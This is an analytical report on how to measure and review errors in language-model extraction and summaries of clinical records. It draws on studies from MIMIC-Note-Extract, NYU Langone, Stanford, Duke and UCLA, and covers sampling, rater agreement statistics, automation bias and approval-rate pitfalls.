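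| Can the reader understand the output and act on it? | Check length and format | Judge it as the intended reader |
| How much harm could an error do? | Suggest a grade from a written rubric | Decide on serious or disputed errors |

The pipeline's suggested harm grades would need checking. When Fox regraded ten missing facts that the pipeline had graded critical, only one seemed critical on a first, blind reading, and six did after a review with more context. All ten still mattered clinically, so the grades could help reviewers sort errors but not decide how dangerous each one is.

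Field extraction should suit this approach better than prose, because the schema is already a list of questions. For every field marked "not documented", a judge could search the record for that item, and nobody would have to compile a list of facts for each patient. Fox and colleagues had no structured fields in their data, so this is still untested. The judge would also miss any fact that has no field. With the schema for the synthetic note, it could check that the extraction includes the instruction to stop apixaban, but nothing would prompt it to look for when the patient should restart the drug.

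## How should a clinician review be run?

Model judges miss most omissions, so clinicians still have to check some of the output against the records. Schwethelm and colleagues describe their dataset of discharge summaries, MIMIC-Note-Extract, and how three doctors reviewed it, in enough detail to serve as a worked example. Other studies show what happens when a team handles a step differently.

### Decide what counts as an error

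The team first has to decide who will use the extracted data and for what, since that determines which mistakes matter. The rating forms for summaries cover qualities such as organisation and brevity, but a review of extracted fields needs a list of error types, with an example of each, written before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, reviewers will settle borderline cases as they come up, probably inconsistently.

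Schwethelm and colleagues used five types of error and a sixth label for items that the doctors could not decide:

| Label | Source text | Extraction | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | sliding-scale insulin on the medication list | no insulin | 231 |
| Incorrect attribute | furosemide (a drug that removes fluid), one dose only | once a day, no end date | 157 |
| Clinically altered meaning | calcium 500 mg, with 1,250 mg in brackets | dose of 1,250 mg | 42 |
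| Fabrication | "Stents x2", no location | coronary artery stents | 14 |
| Incorrect boundaries | scan report that ends with a possible bowel obstruction | passage that stops just before the obstruction | 10 |
| Ambiguous | simethicone (for trapped gas) 40–80 mg as needed | dose of 80 mg | 992 |

These labels describe the kind of error, not how dangerous it is. The furosemide error is labelled "incorrect attribute", but a patient who takes the drug every day instead of once could become badly dehydrated. The calcium error has a more alarming label but would probably do less harm.

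### Targeted checks, then a frozen system

Before a formal review, most teams try the system on a few patients. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) spent eight months with seven cancer research teams for *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* They built Libretto, a tool that lets clinicians set up extractions without programming, and the teams used it for 14 tasks, such as finding a patient's cancer stage. Most of the teams' researchers had reviewed charts by hand, but they preferred quick checks to labelling a full set of patients. One researcher would check five patients at a time, adjust the prompt, and run the extraction on 100 once the results looked right.

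Some patients had 500 notes, so labelling even a modest sample would have taken a lot of time. Experts can also guess which patients a model will probably get wrong. One expert wanted to see a patient whose cancer was stage 2 at first and stage 4 later, because a model could easily report the wrong stage. A few patients like that may expose more faults than a hundred random ones, and each fault suggests how to improve the prompt.

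But these checks can't be used to estimate accuracy, since the patients aren't typical and the prompt keeps changing. Small batches also miss uncommon errors. If a prompt fails on 10% of patients, a batch of five will show no errors 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Experts can also misjudge which fields will be hard to extract. One researcher expected cancer stage to be easy and the reasons for treatment decisions to be hard. But stage was one of the hardest tasks, because different doctors record different kinds of stage and a patient's stage changes over time. The model extracted reasons fairly easily, since it could answer in free text. A review of only the fields expected to be hard would have missed the difficulty with stage. The teams also noticed no hallucinations in any project, but nobody did a blinded review, so they may have missed some.

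Targeted checks are most useful during development. When they stop revealing new faults, the team should freeze the model, prompt and schema and draw new cases for the formal review. Schwethelm and colleagues froze their software before the review and did not correct the errors that the doctors found, so the measured accuracy applies to the dataset that other researchers will download. A team that changes its prompt after the review needs new cases, because the old cases will have influenced the new prompt. It can keep the difficult patients as a separate test with its own score.

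### How many cases?

Schwethelm and colleagues used a standard formula for the number of cases, where *p* is the expected accuracy, *m* is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence:

- cases needed = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

They expected an accuracy of 0.80 and accepted a margin of error of 0.06. The required sample size was 3.84 × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.0036 = 170.7, so they reviewed 171 cases for each of ten sections of the discharge summary. A case is one section of one patient's summary.

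The margin shrinks if accuracy is higher than expected. At 95% accuracy, 171 cases give a margin of about 3.3 percentage points. Halving the original margin to 3 percentage points would have required 683 cases per section, about four times as many.

A sample of 171 is still small for detecting rare errors. An error that affects 1% of cases has an 18% chance of not appearing in the sample (0.99¹⁷¹). A hospital worried about invented allergies would need a much larger sample for that field.

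The number of cases matters more than the number of items, because errors in the same case tend to have the same cause. The doctors made 2,761 judgements about past medical history. If these were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points. The team drew 171 whole cases at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculated the accuracy. They did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results gave a margin of 1.5 percentage points, nearly twice as wide.

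In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in a heart-procedure registry and scored 4,214 answers, but these covered only 25 patients. If a model makes one mistake on a question that applies to all 25, its measured accuracy is 96%, but its true accuracy could easily be 80%.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on the mix of patients in the sample. Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, had models calculate a score that uses age and other illnesses to predict a patient's risk of death. They used the German diagnosis lists of 200 orthopaedic patients, 50 from each of four grades of general health. The best model gave exactly the right score for 98% of the healthiest group and 56% of the sickest,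 or 78.5% overall. In a hospital with 40% of its patients in each of the two healthier grades and 10% in each of the others, the same model would be right for about 88% of patients. Sampling equal numbers from each group is a good way to measure accuracy within groups, but the overall figure should then be weighted by each group's share of the hospital's patients.

### What reviewers see

The doctors who checked MIMIC-Note-Extract saw the source text and the extraction side by side. This is quick, and a doctor can accept a correct value however the model words it. But the extraction may influence how the doctor reads the source. A doctor who has just read "coronary artery stents" in the extraction may not notice that "Stents x2" in the source gives no location.

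Matheson and colleagues avoided this by having two trained abstractors (staff who extract registry data from records) answer every question before seeing any output. That takes more work, and someone still has to decide whether a differently worded answer is right. As a compromise, the reviewer can read the source first, note the facts that matter for the intended use, and then open the extraction. This should help most with omissions. Libretto highlights the phrase behind each extracted value, which its users liked because it made checking easy, but highlights can't show a reviewer facts the model left out.

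Reviewers should also not know whether a person or a model produced an answer, if the team can hide it. Van Koevorden and colleagues blinded the first step of their review of head and neck cancer records. A hospital could do the same by mixing its staff's extractions with the model's, in the same format. It could then also measure the staff's error rate, which is the fairest comparison for the model's. The source is easier to hide in forms than in prose, which often has a recognisable style.

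### Two reviewers, and agreement by chance

One reviewer's judgement may be idiosyncratic, so some cases need a second, independent review. For each section, two of the three doctors reviewed 50 of the 171 cases and one doctor reviewed the other 121. This gave 221 reviews per section and 2,210 in total.

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of items that both reviewers labelled the same way. It misleads when most items are correct, because two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree on nearly everything, even if they never notice the same error. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both try to correct for this:

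- corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Kappa imagines two reviewers who label items at random but keep to their usual rates, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out. AC1 assumes that reviewers guess only some of the time. If both reviewers mark the same share of items, *q*, as wrong, then:

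- chance agreement for kappa = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²
- chance agreement for AC1 = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Suppose two doctors review the same 100 items and each marks five as wrong. The agreement expected by chance is 0.905 when calculated for kappa and 0.095 when calculated for AC1.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the item correct | 92 | 90 |
| Both mark it wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Only one marks it wrong | 6 | 10 |
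| Raw agreement | 94% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on errors | 0.40 | 0 |

Pair 1 agrees on 94% of items, but its kappa is only 0.37, a mismatch statisticians call the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that this tends to happen when one of two labels applies to more than 60% of items, and recommends AC1 in such cases. In a review of a good extraction system, "correct" applies to over 90% of items. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) explains that kappa and AC1 are equal when the two labels are equally common, and that AC1 otherwise stays closer to raw agreement.

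This is also AC1's weakness, because a reader who sees only AC1 can mistake an unreliable review for a reliable one. The doctors in pair 2 never mark the same error, yet their AC1 is 0.89. The usual verbal labels make this worse. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for the same set of psychiatric diagnoses. Geijer and colleagues consider these labels inappropriate for AC1 because they were meant for kappa.

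The last row of the table is easier to interpret:

- agreement on errors = 2 × items both mark wrong ÷ (items the first marks wrong + items the second marks wrong)

This is the F1 score of one doctor's error list against the other's. It leaves out the items that both doctors approve, so a team should report it alongside kappa or AC1.

Schwethelm and colleagues report agreement between doctors as AC1, which ranged from 0.884 to 0.998 across the ten sections. It was 0.901 for past medical history, but a rough calculation suggests that the doctors seldom found the same errors there. They marked about 5.1% of items in that section as wrong. If two doctors each marked 5.1% and never chose the same item, they would disagree on 10.2% of items, and they actually disagreed on 9.6%. The overlap would be larger if the double-reviewed cases contained more errors than the rest, as they may have. Still,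 the two doctors' labels matched on every item in only 28 of the 50 lists.

### Settling disagreements

MIMIC-Note-Extract counts a disagreement between two doctors as half right. This is reasonable for estimating an average, but it doesn't show which doctor was correct. The true error rate for past medical history would be well above 5% if most of the errors that only one doctor marked were real, and lower if most were false alarms.

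Reviewers can settle disagreements by discussion, provided the team keeps the original ratings. Matheson and colleagues' two abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers and talked through the rest. Alternatively, one expert can have the final say, as a medical physicist did in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*. Discussion often reveals that the reviewers used different definitions, not that one of them was careless. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, which extracted data from journal articles, adjudicators corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited, mainly because people had disagreed about what counted as data sharing. When definitions differ, the team should rewrite the definition and recheck earlier cases.

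### When the human answer is wrong

Even an answer that human reviewers agree on can be wrong. Fox and colleagues found that every clinician-written note they audited differed from its transcript, and structured data has similar problems. In the case report form study, staff left 24 dates blank for a score of how well patients cope with daily life, although 23 of the dates were in the notes. The model filled in all 24 and got 14 right, but the comparison with the original data counted every one as a mismatch.

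*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with a human research assistant at extracting data from 49 ultrasound reports about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the womb lining grows elsewhere. The schema had 185 fields, and an expert had checked the reference answers. The assistant was right on 98.4% of fields and the best model on 86.0%, an average of about three errors per report for the assistant and 26 for the model.

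The assistant and the model made different kinds of mistake. The assistant seldom misunderstood a report but sometimes broke the data-entry rules, for example by reading a three-dimensional measurement correctly but not splitting it across three fields. The model did better on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%) than on free text (80.0%) and fixed categories (77.3%), where it had to interpret negation and match terms. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall 86.0%, since 157 of the fields were categorical, but the order is plausible. Li and colleagues suggest letting software catch the rule-breaking and sending the fields that need interpretation to a person. Although the two kinds of error are complementary, the model made nearly nine times as many errors, so it would be a poor substitute for the assistant.

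In Borcard and colleagues' study, the gap between people and model was much smaller. Two surgeons and a chiropractor scored all 200 patients separately and then agreed on a score for each. GPT-5, working without the raters' written guidelines, gave a different score for 51 patients. The raters re-examined those cases and decided that the model had been right in 17 (33%) and their own consensus in 22. In the other 12, the diagnosis list was too vague to decide, for instance because it included kidney disease but not its severity.

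GPT-5's accuracy was 74.5% against the original consensus. Applying the 17 corrections and excluding the 12 undecidable cases raises it to 88%, while the human consensus scores 91%. This was the model's most favourable result among the four set-ups that the raters re-examined. In the other three, the model was right in 16% to 26% of discrepant cases.

This kind of recheck has two biases. The raters knew which score was theirs, so they may have favoured it. But they rechecked only disagreements, which could only raise the model's score, because mistakes shared by the model and the humans still counted as correct. Shared mistakes do happen. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, at least one of two human reviewers also erred in four of the model's eight failures. A fairer recheck would use new reviewers, hide where each answer came from,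 and include a random sample of the cases on which everyone had agreed.

### Items, cases and questions

The same judgements can produce very different accuracy figures, depending on whether the unit is a single item or a whole case, which counts as correct only if every item in it is. In MIMIC-Note-Extract, the gap was widest for past medical history:

| Section | Items per review | Accuracy by item | Accuracy by case |
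|---|---|---|---|
| Past medical history | 12.5 | 95.2% | 72.8% |
| Physical examination | 16.8 | 95.2% | 80.7% |
| Discharge medications | 10.3 | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| Pertinent results | 2.6 | 92.2% | 89.5% |

Which section looks worst depends on whether accuracy is measured by item or by case. Pertinent results (scans and laboratory findings) has the lowest accuracy by item but the highest of these four by case, because a typical case has only two or three items that could be wrong.

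Case accuracy can't be calculated from item accuracy alone. If errors in past medical history were scattered at random, a list of 12.5 items would be free of errors about 54% of the time (0.952¹²·⁵). The actual figure was much higher because errors clustered in certain lists. This clustering is useful to a hospital if it can learn to recognise those lists and send them to a person.

A third unit is the question, or field. In Matheson and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the models' answers were correct, but accuracy was 84.0% when every question counted equally. The first figure is higher because easy questions applied to more patients and so contributed more answers. Accuracy averaged 96% on questions about medications and simple events and 62% on questions about when something happened. It was 12% on the reason for the patient's visit to the heart-catheter laboratory. The models were instructed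 to decline when unsure, but they did so on only 1% of answers. Two of the study's four authors work for Carta Healthcare, which ran the study, and the other two advise the company.

The 98% agreement between human abstractors is also an average. Matheson and colleagues didn't record agreement for each type of question, so the abstractors may have agreed much less often on the questions that the models got wrong most often.

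### Items that nobody can judge

The doctors marked 551 of the 2,281 discharge medication judgements (24.2%) as ambiguous. Schwethelm and colleagues exclude these when they calculate the accuracy of 97.2%. Accuracy would be about 74% if all 551 counted as wrong and about 98% if they all counted as correct.

Most of the disagreement over these items arose because the source left out a drug's strength. One doctor routinely called such items ambiguous while the others approved them, so the 24.2% partly reflects that doctor's habit. The published agreement figures don't show this because they combine "ambiguous" and "approved" into one label.

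A review should report what shares of the extracted items were correct, wrong and impossible to judge. Leaving out the items that can't be judged avoids penalizing the model for a drug strength that isn't in the note, but a pharmacist still needs that strength to supply the drug. The review should also explain why items couldn't be judged, because a better model won't solve the problem if the information is usually missing from the notes.

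### Report by field and severity

Across all sections, doctors marked 231 omissions, about 16 for every fabrication, counting an error twice if two doctors marked it. Of these omissions, 169 were in the physical examination and past medical history. Discharge medications had 21 omissions and seven fabrications, a ratio of only three to one, so the totals would mislead a hospital that wants to use the medication lists.

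*Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also recommends comparing each field with expert extraction and breaking the results down by demographic group to look for bias. It adds two checks that need less of clinicians' time. Software can look for implausible or contradictory values, and researchers can run the same analysis on model-extracted and human-extracted data to see whether the results match. Schwethelm and colleagues ran a check like the first when they compared patients' recorded sex with the hospital's tables. Only 122 admissions differed, and most of those notes mentioned that the patient was transgender or described a transition, so those mismatches weren't extraction errors. The second check suits a research registry but is little help in judging whether one patient's list is safe to use.

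The MIMIC-Note-Extract results don't include severity, so an omitted insulin prescription counts the same as an omitted normal finding. Accuracy in the radiotherapy study also penalised omitting which side of the body to treat as much as omitting the lymph nodes, so two observers later rated the severity of each of the eight disagreements. The best time to rate severity is during the review, while the doctor still has the record open. This needn't take long, because only the errors need a rating. In MIMIC-Note-Extract, that would have been 454 of the 13,744 judgements, or about 3%.

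## Do clinicians catch the errors in everyday use?

In everyday use, clinicians check drafts with patients waiting, so they have less time to look for errors than in a formal review, where they have the source open and a list of error types. Reviewers in the PDSQI-9 and CARE studies took about ten minutes per summary. At that pace, a doctor with 26 patients a day would spend more than four hours checking drafts, so most everyday checks have to be much quicker. Formal reviews also record the errors that reviewers find, while mistakes in the drafts that doctors sign usually go uncounted.

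### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output without checking it carefully enough. A doctor may accept a false statement because the software produced it, or may not look for a problem because the output doesn't mention one.

Bala (2026) argues that a tool that is usually right encourages this, in a commentary on a trial of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. One note listed diabetes for a patient who didn't have it, and another included an instruction for a patient to start taking aspirin that nobody had prescribed. But 94.7% of the notes were free of serious errors. At that rate, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see about one with a serious error, and would have to read all 20 carefully to find it.

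Omissions were the most common error in that trial. According to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 notes and found accidental omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, told *Federal Practitioner* that models fill gaps with plausible language that can "mask omissions and make errors harder to catch". An AI scribe also can't record an examination finding that the doctor doesn't say aloud.

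Human checking can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking may be less effective for text from language models, because their false sentences usually read as well as true ones. Speech-recognition errors often produce sentences that make no sense, which alerts the reader.

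### Residents at NYU Langone

A study at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, is often cited as an example of automation bias, but its design leaves other explanations open. For *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) selected 100 general medicine admissions. Each had two summaries of the hospital stay, one written by the patient's clinicians and one generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited both summaries without being told who or what had written each one. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary. This was a simulation, so none of the edited summaries went to patients or their doctors.

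The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. These percentages adjust for length, and the AI drafts were longer. They changed 617 characters in the AI drafts and 782 in the physicians' drafts, a difference that could be due to chance.

Eight senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions, also without being told who had written them. They rated the AI versions as more complete. They then judged which version was freer from confabulations, meaning hallucinations and other erroneous entries. They preferred the physicians' version in 52 of 200 comparisons, though only slightly in 43 of those, and the AI version in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129.

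In an interview for *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), Small warned that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct. But the residents didn't know which drafts came from AI, although some may have recognised the style. If they checked the AI drafts less carefully, the polished writing may have reassured them more than trust in a computer did. The paper lists automation bias as one possible cause of the extra errors, along with the model's training data, the prompt, how the software processed the notes and the study design.

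The senior doctors rated only the edited versions, so the study can't show what share of the errors the residents caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI draft starts with ten errors and a physician's with five, and that residents catch 60% of the errors in each. The AI version would still have four errors and the physician's two, even though the residents checked both equally well. The AI drafts may well have started with more errors, because the older models couldn't process a whole record at once and had to work from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround.

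Ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may also not have been enough to detect subtle errors, as Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out in a commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*. A doctor who has treated the patient for a week has an advantage in spotting them.

### Drafts in live use at Stanford

François Grolleau and colleagues tested AI-drafted discharge summaries with treating doctors at Stanford Health Care and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026 (Stanford University, 2026). Every night, their system used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarize each patient's stay and emailed the summary to the patient's doctor. The software wrote a first draft, revised it against the notes in date order and added citations (TechTarget, *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*).

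Over ten weeks in 2025, the system produced 1,274 drafts covering 384 discharges. The 11 doctors used AI text in 219 of the final discharge summaries (57%) and gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. *MedAgentBrief*, the team's conference abstract, gives their ratings of the harm that each draft could cause if nobody edited it:

| Potential harm from the unedited draft | Drafts |
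|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Mild, unlikely | 9 |
| Mild, likely | 1 |
| Mild, extremely likely | 1 |
| Moderate, likely | 1 |

Two independent investigators examined the draft rated as likely to cause moderate harm and concluded that it posed no risk, according to TechTarget.

These results are encouraging for the drafts but don't show how well the doctors checked them. The ratings describe the text before editing, and the study's main outcomes didn't include the number of errors left in the signed summaries. According to the paper, as quoted by TechTarget, the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". But the doctors could report only the omissions they had identified, so this doesn't show that every omission was identifiable. Physicians' comments on chart summaries in the San Diego study by Kahl and colleagues had the same limitation.

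The doctors also chose which drafts to rate. They gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use (7%). If they rejected some drafts because of errors, the worst ones are underrepresented in the ratings. Suppose that 10% of the used drafts and 30% of the unused ones could cause harm. A sample of 88 used and 12 unused drafts would then contain about 12 potentially harmful ones, which is the number the doctors reported. The rate across all 384 discharges, however, would be 19%.

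Even a random sample of 100 would be too small to rule out rare, severe harm.

Users of other tools have also given feedback on only a small share of outputs. At Stanford, clinicians commented on 124 of 783 summaries (16%) from a different summary tool, according to *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, by Liang, Colston and colleagues. At Duke Health in North Carolina, users rated 277 of 6,641 responses (4.2%) from Scout, a tool that searches patients' records and answers questions about them. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, notes that some users gave low ratings to report a problem. Self-selected feedback can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, as well as better. It can reveal kinds of error that the developers hadn't expected, but it can't reliably measure how common they are.

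A random audit can still miss errors when clinicians review their own notes, as they did in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*. A doctor who overlooked a missing allergy when signing a note may well overlook it again in the audit. A second clinician should check a random sample of signed documents against the records, including cases in which the doctor discarded the draft.

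### What a 94% approval rate measures

A reviewer may approve an extracted value because it is correct or without checking it, and the approval rate counts both as successes. *HARMON-E* (Gupta, Pramanik and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts 103 variables from the records of people with melanoma, a skin cancer. The system's average F1 was 0.93 against data that professional abstractors had collected.

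The team then loaded the extractions into a review program, where abstractors saw each value beside the source note, with the supporting passage highlighted. Of 13,609 data points, the abstractors approved 94.1%, edited 1.7% and added 4.2% that were missing.

The three shares add up to 100%, so the total includes items the system hadn't extracted. Of the values it did extract, the abstractors approved 98.2% (94.1 ÷ 95.8). A company could truthfully advertise that higher figure, but the figure leaves out all omissions, which made up most of the errors the abstractors found.

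The test was more demanding than ordinary approval for two reasons. The team chose patients whose extractions differed most from the existing data, so the approval rate might be higher for typical patients. The reviewers were specialists in this work rather than doctors trying to finish a shift. However, the review covered only diagnosis, staging, surgery, radiation and medication. It left out imaging, where the system's precision was 0.69, and cancer recurrence, where its recall was 0.74. Nine of the ten authors worked for Triomics or Ontada, the two companies involved.

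The approval rate also depends on how many errors the reviewers noticed. If they noticed only some, the true share of correct items would be lower:

| Share of errors that reviewers notice | Approval rate | Items that are actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.1% | 94% |
| 75% | 94.1% | 92% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 89% |
| 25% | 94.1% | 79% |

This calculation assumes that reviewers overlook wrong and missing values equally often and never change a correct one. The approval rate can't show which row applies. Since the abstractors added 4.2% of the items, they must have read beyond the highlighted passages at least sometimes, so the last row seems unlikely.

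A hospital could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. It would change or delete values in copies of some extractions, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many of the changes reviewers corrected. If they corrected 75 of 100, the second row would be a reasonable estimate. The planted errors should resemble the model's own, because reviewers will catch an absurd dose more easily than a plausible wrong date. The hospital should also count altered and deleted values separately, since a reviewer who catches nearly every wrong dose may still miss most deletions. It must remove the planted errors before anyone uses the data.

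### Edits and time saved

How much a clinician edits a draft is another weak measure of its quality. Inserting "no" before "pulmonary embolism" adds only three characters, including the space, but reverses the result of a scan, while replacing "twice daily" with the medical abbreviation "BID" changes far more characters and keeps the meaning the same. Few edits may mean that the draft needed little correction or that the clinician skimmed it.

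Heavy editing is also hard to interpret. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in hospital pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The edits could have corrected dangerous advice or just made the reply sound more like the clinician. Someone has to sample and classify the edits to find out, which would also show which errors the model makes most often.

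Doctors can greatly overestimate how much time they save. In the study by Grolleau and colleagues, more than 65% of doctors thought the drafts saved time, and nearly a third estimated more than 15 minutes per summary. *MedAgentBrief* reports that, of the seven doctors with earlier data for comparison, five spent up to 2.9 minutes less on discharge summaries and two spent up to 1.5 minutes more. The logs measured only time spent in the discharge summary, so they may have missed time that doctors spent reading the emailed drafts or saved by not searching the chart.

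The doctors' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, which is a benefit if the drafts caused it. However, the study had no control group, and only ten doctors answered both surveys. Even if the drafts did cause the fall, doctors could feel less exhausted because the drafts are good or because they put too little effort into checking them. Documentation time could fall for either reason too, so a hospital also needs to measure the errors in signed documents.

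### Links to the source

After its study, NYU Langone added links from each statement in the tool's drafts to its source note. Liang and colleagues found that clinicians especially valued citations in the Stanford summary tool.

The trial of Scout is the most rigorous test in this report of a tool with source links. Gao and colleagues recruited 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties. Each completed ten tasks based on real patients' records, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They used Scout for five tasks and the record alone for the other five, and the researchers randomised which method came first. When using Scout, participants had to verify their work through its links or in the record. Senior physicians then scored the results without knowing which method had produced them.

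With Scout, the typical time per case fell by 37.6%, from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes. Completeness was 0.84 points higher on a scale of 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.24), while the small differences in accuracy and relevance, rated on the same scale, could have been due to chance. People who search a long record by hand also miss things, and a tool that finds more of the relevant notes can reduce those omissions.

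Participants nevertheless rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident about facts they have found themselves. Some doubt may be useful, since it gives clinicians a reason to open the links. The participants had only brief training, so with more use they might become less doubtful and check less often.

The trial can't show how much the links contributed, because participants had either all of Scout or none of it. The average scores also can't show how many of Scout's errors participants corrected.

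A link to the source can make an error more convincing. When the team checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand, few were unsupported, but some of those relied on old information that later notes contradicted. Suppose a summary says that a patient takes apixaban and links to a medication list from March, but a doctor stopped the drug in June. A reader who follows the link will find the statement confirmed. The link should show the date of the source, and for medications the software should look for later changes. Links also can't direct readers to facts that the summary omits.

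### Rule checks and high-risk fields

Software can catch some errors before a clinician sees the output. In *HARMON-E*, a set of rules rejects values of the wrong type, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts between notes. The rules raised precision from 82.1% to 94.1% and recall from 90.7% to 92.4%. They mainly removed wrong or duplicate entries and did much less to recover missing ones.

A rule can check for an omission that someone has anticipated. For the synthetic note, the software could require a stop instruction, or an explicit "not documented", whenever a patient takes an anticoagulant and has a colonoscopy planned. It could also flag an implausible dose of 50 mg, but it could not detect an error in a plausible dose of 2.5 mg without comparing it with the note.

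*AgenticSum* (2026) describes a system that finds weakly supported passages in a prose draft and revises them before a clinician signs it. This should leave clinicians fewer errors to catch. But the remaining errors will probably be rarer and more plausible, so clinicians could catch a smaller share of them even as the drafts improve. A hospital should therefore measure errors in signed documents again after adding an automatic check.

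Clinicians can also check fewer fields more carefully. A ten-minute review of all 103 variables in *HARMON-E* would allow less than six seconds for each. If an expert reviewed only ten, they would have a minute for each, enough to read the source passage and look for later notes. Which fields to review should depend on how often the model gets them wrong and how much harm an error could do. Medication end dates are a good candidate if a hospital will use them in treatment, because *HARMON-E* had an F1 of only 85.5% on them and a wrong date could make it look as if a patient is still taking a drug.

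The list of high-risk fields should include some where the model found no value. Reviewers should check an allergy field marked "not documented", for example, because the model may have missed an allergy that the record mentions. They should also check a random sample of the remaining fields, because experts can misjudge which ones are hard to extract, as one did with cancer stage in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues.

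### Training and a trial at UCLA

Hospitals usually tell clinicians to review AI output, and some train them to do it. Duke required Scout's users to complete an introduction that included a video. Small and colleagues want clinicians to learn which parts of a draft to check, but noted in 2025 that best practices had not yet been established. They also called for research on whether adding disclaimers or asking doctors to confirm that they have reviewed a draft improves the result. A click on a confirmation box helps assign responsibility but is poor evidence that the doctor opened the source.

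A larger trial at UCLA Health in Los Angeles tests a tool that summarises patients' notes before clinic visits. According to its registry entry (NCT07438743, reproduced by Syfrah, 2026), 284 clinicians are randomly assigned to use the tool or continue as usual for 90 days. Those with the tool also get a training module, a tip sheet and weekly question sessions for the first three weeks. The entry has no results, but it was last updated in March, before the trial was due to finish on 1 May 2026.

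The main outcome is how demanding clinicians find their preparation for visits, so even a clear success wouldn't show whether they catch errors. Missed errors would also be hard to study, because the tool's summaries are for reading only and the system doesn't store them in the patient's chart. If a summary omits an allergy and the doctor then prescribes the wrong antibiotic, the chart will contain the prescription but not the summary the doctor read. Investigators would need a saved copy of each summary to trace such mistakes.
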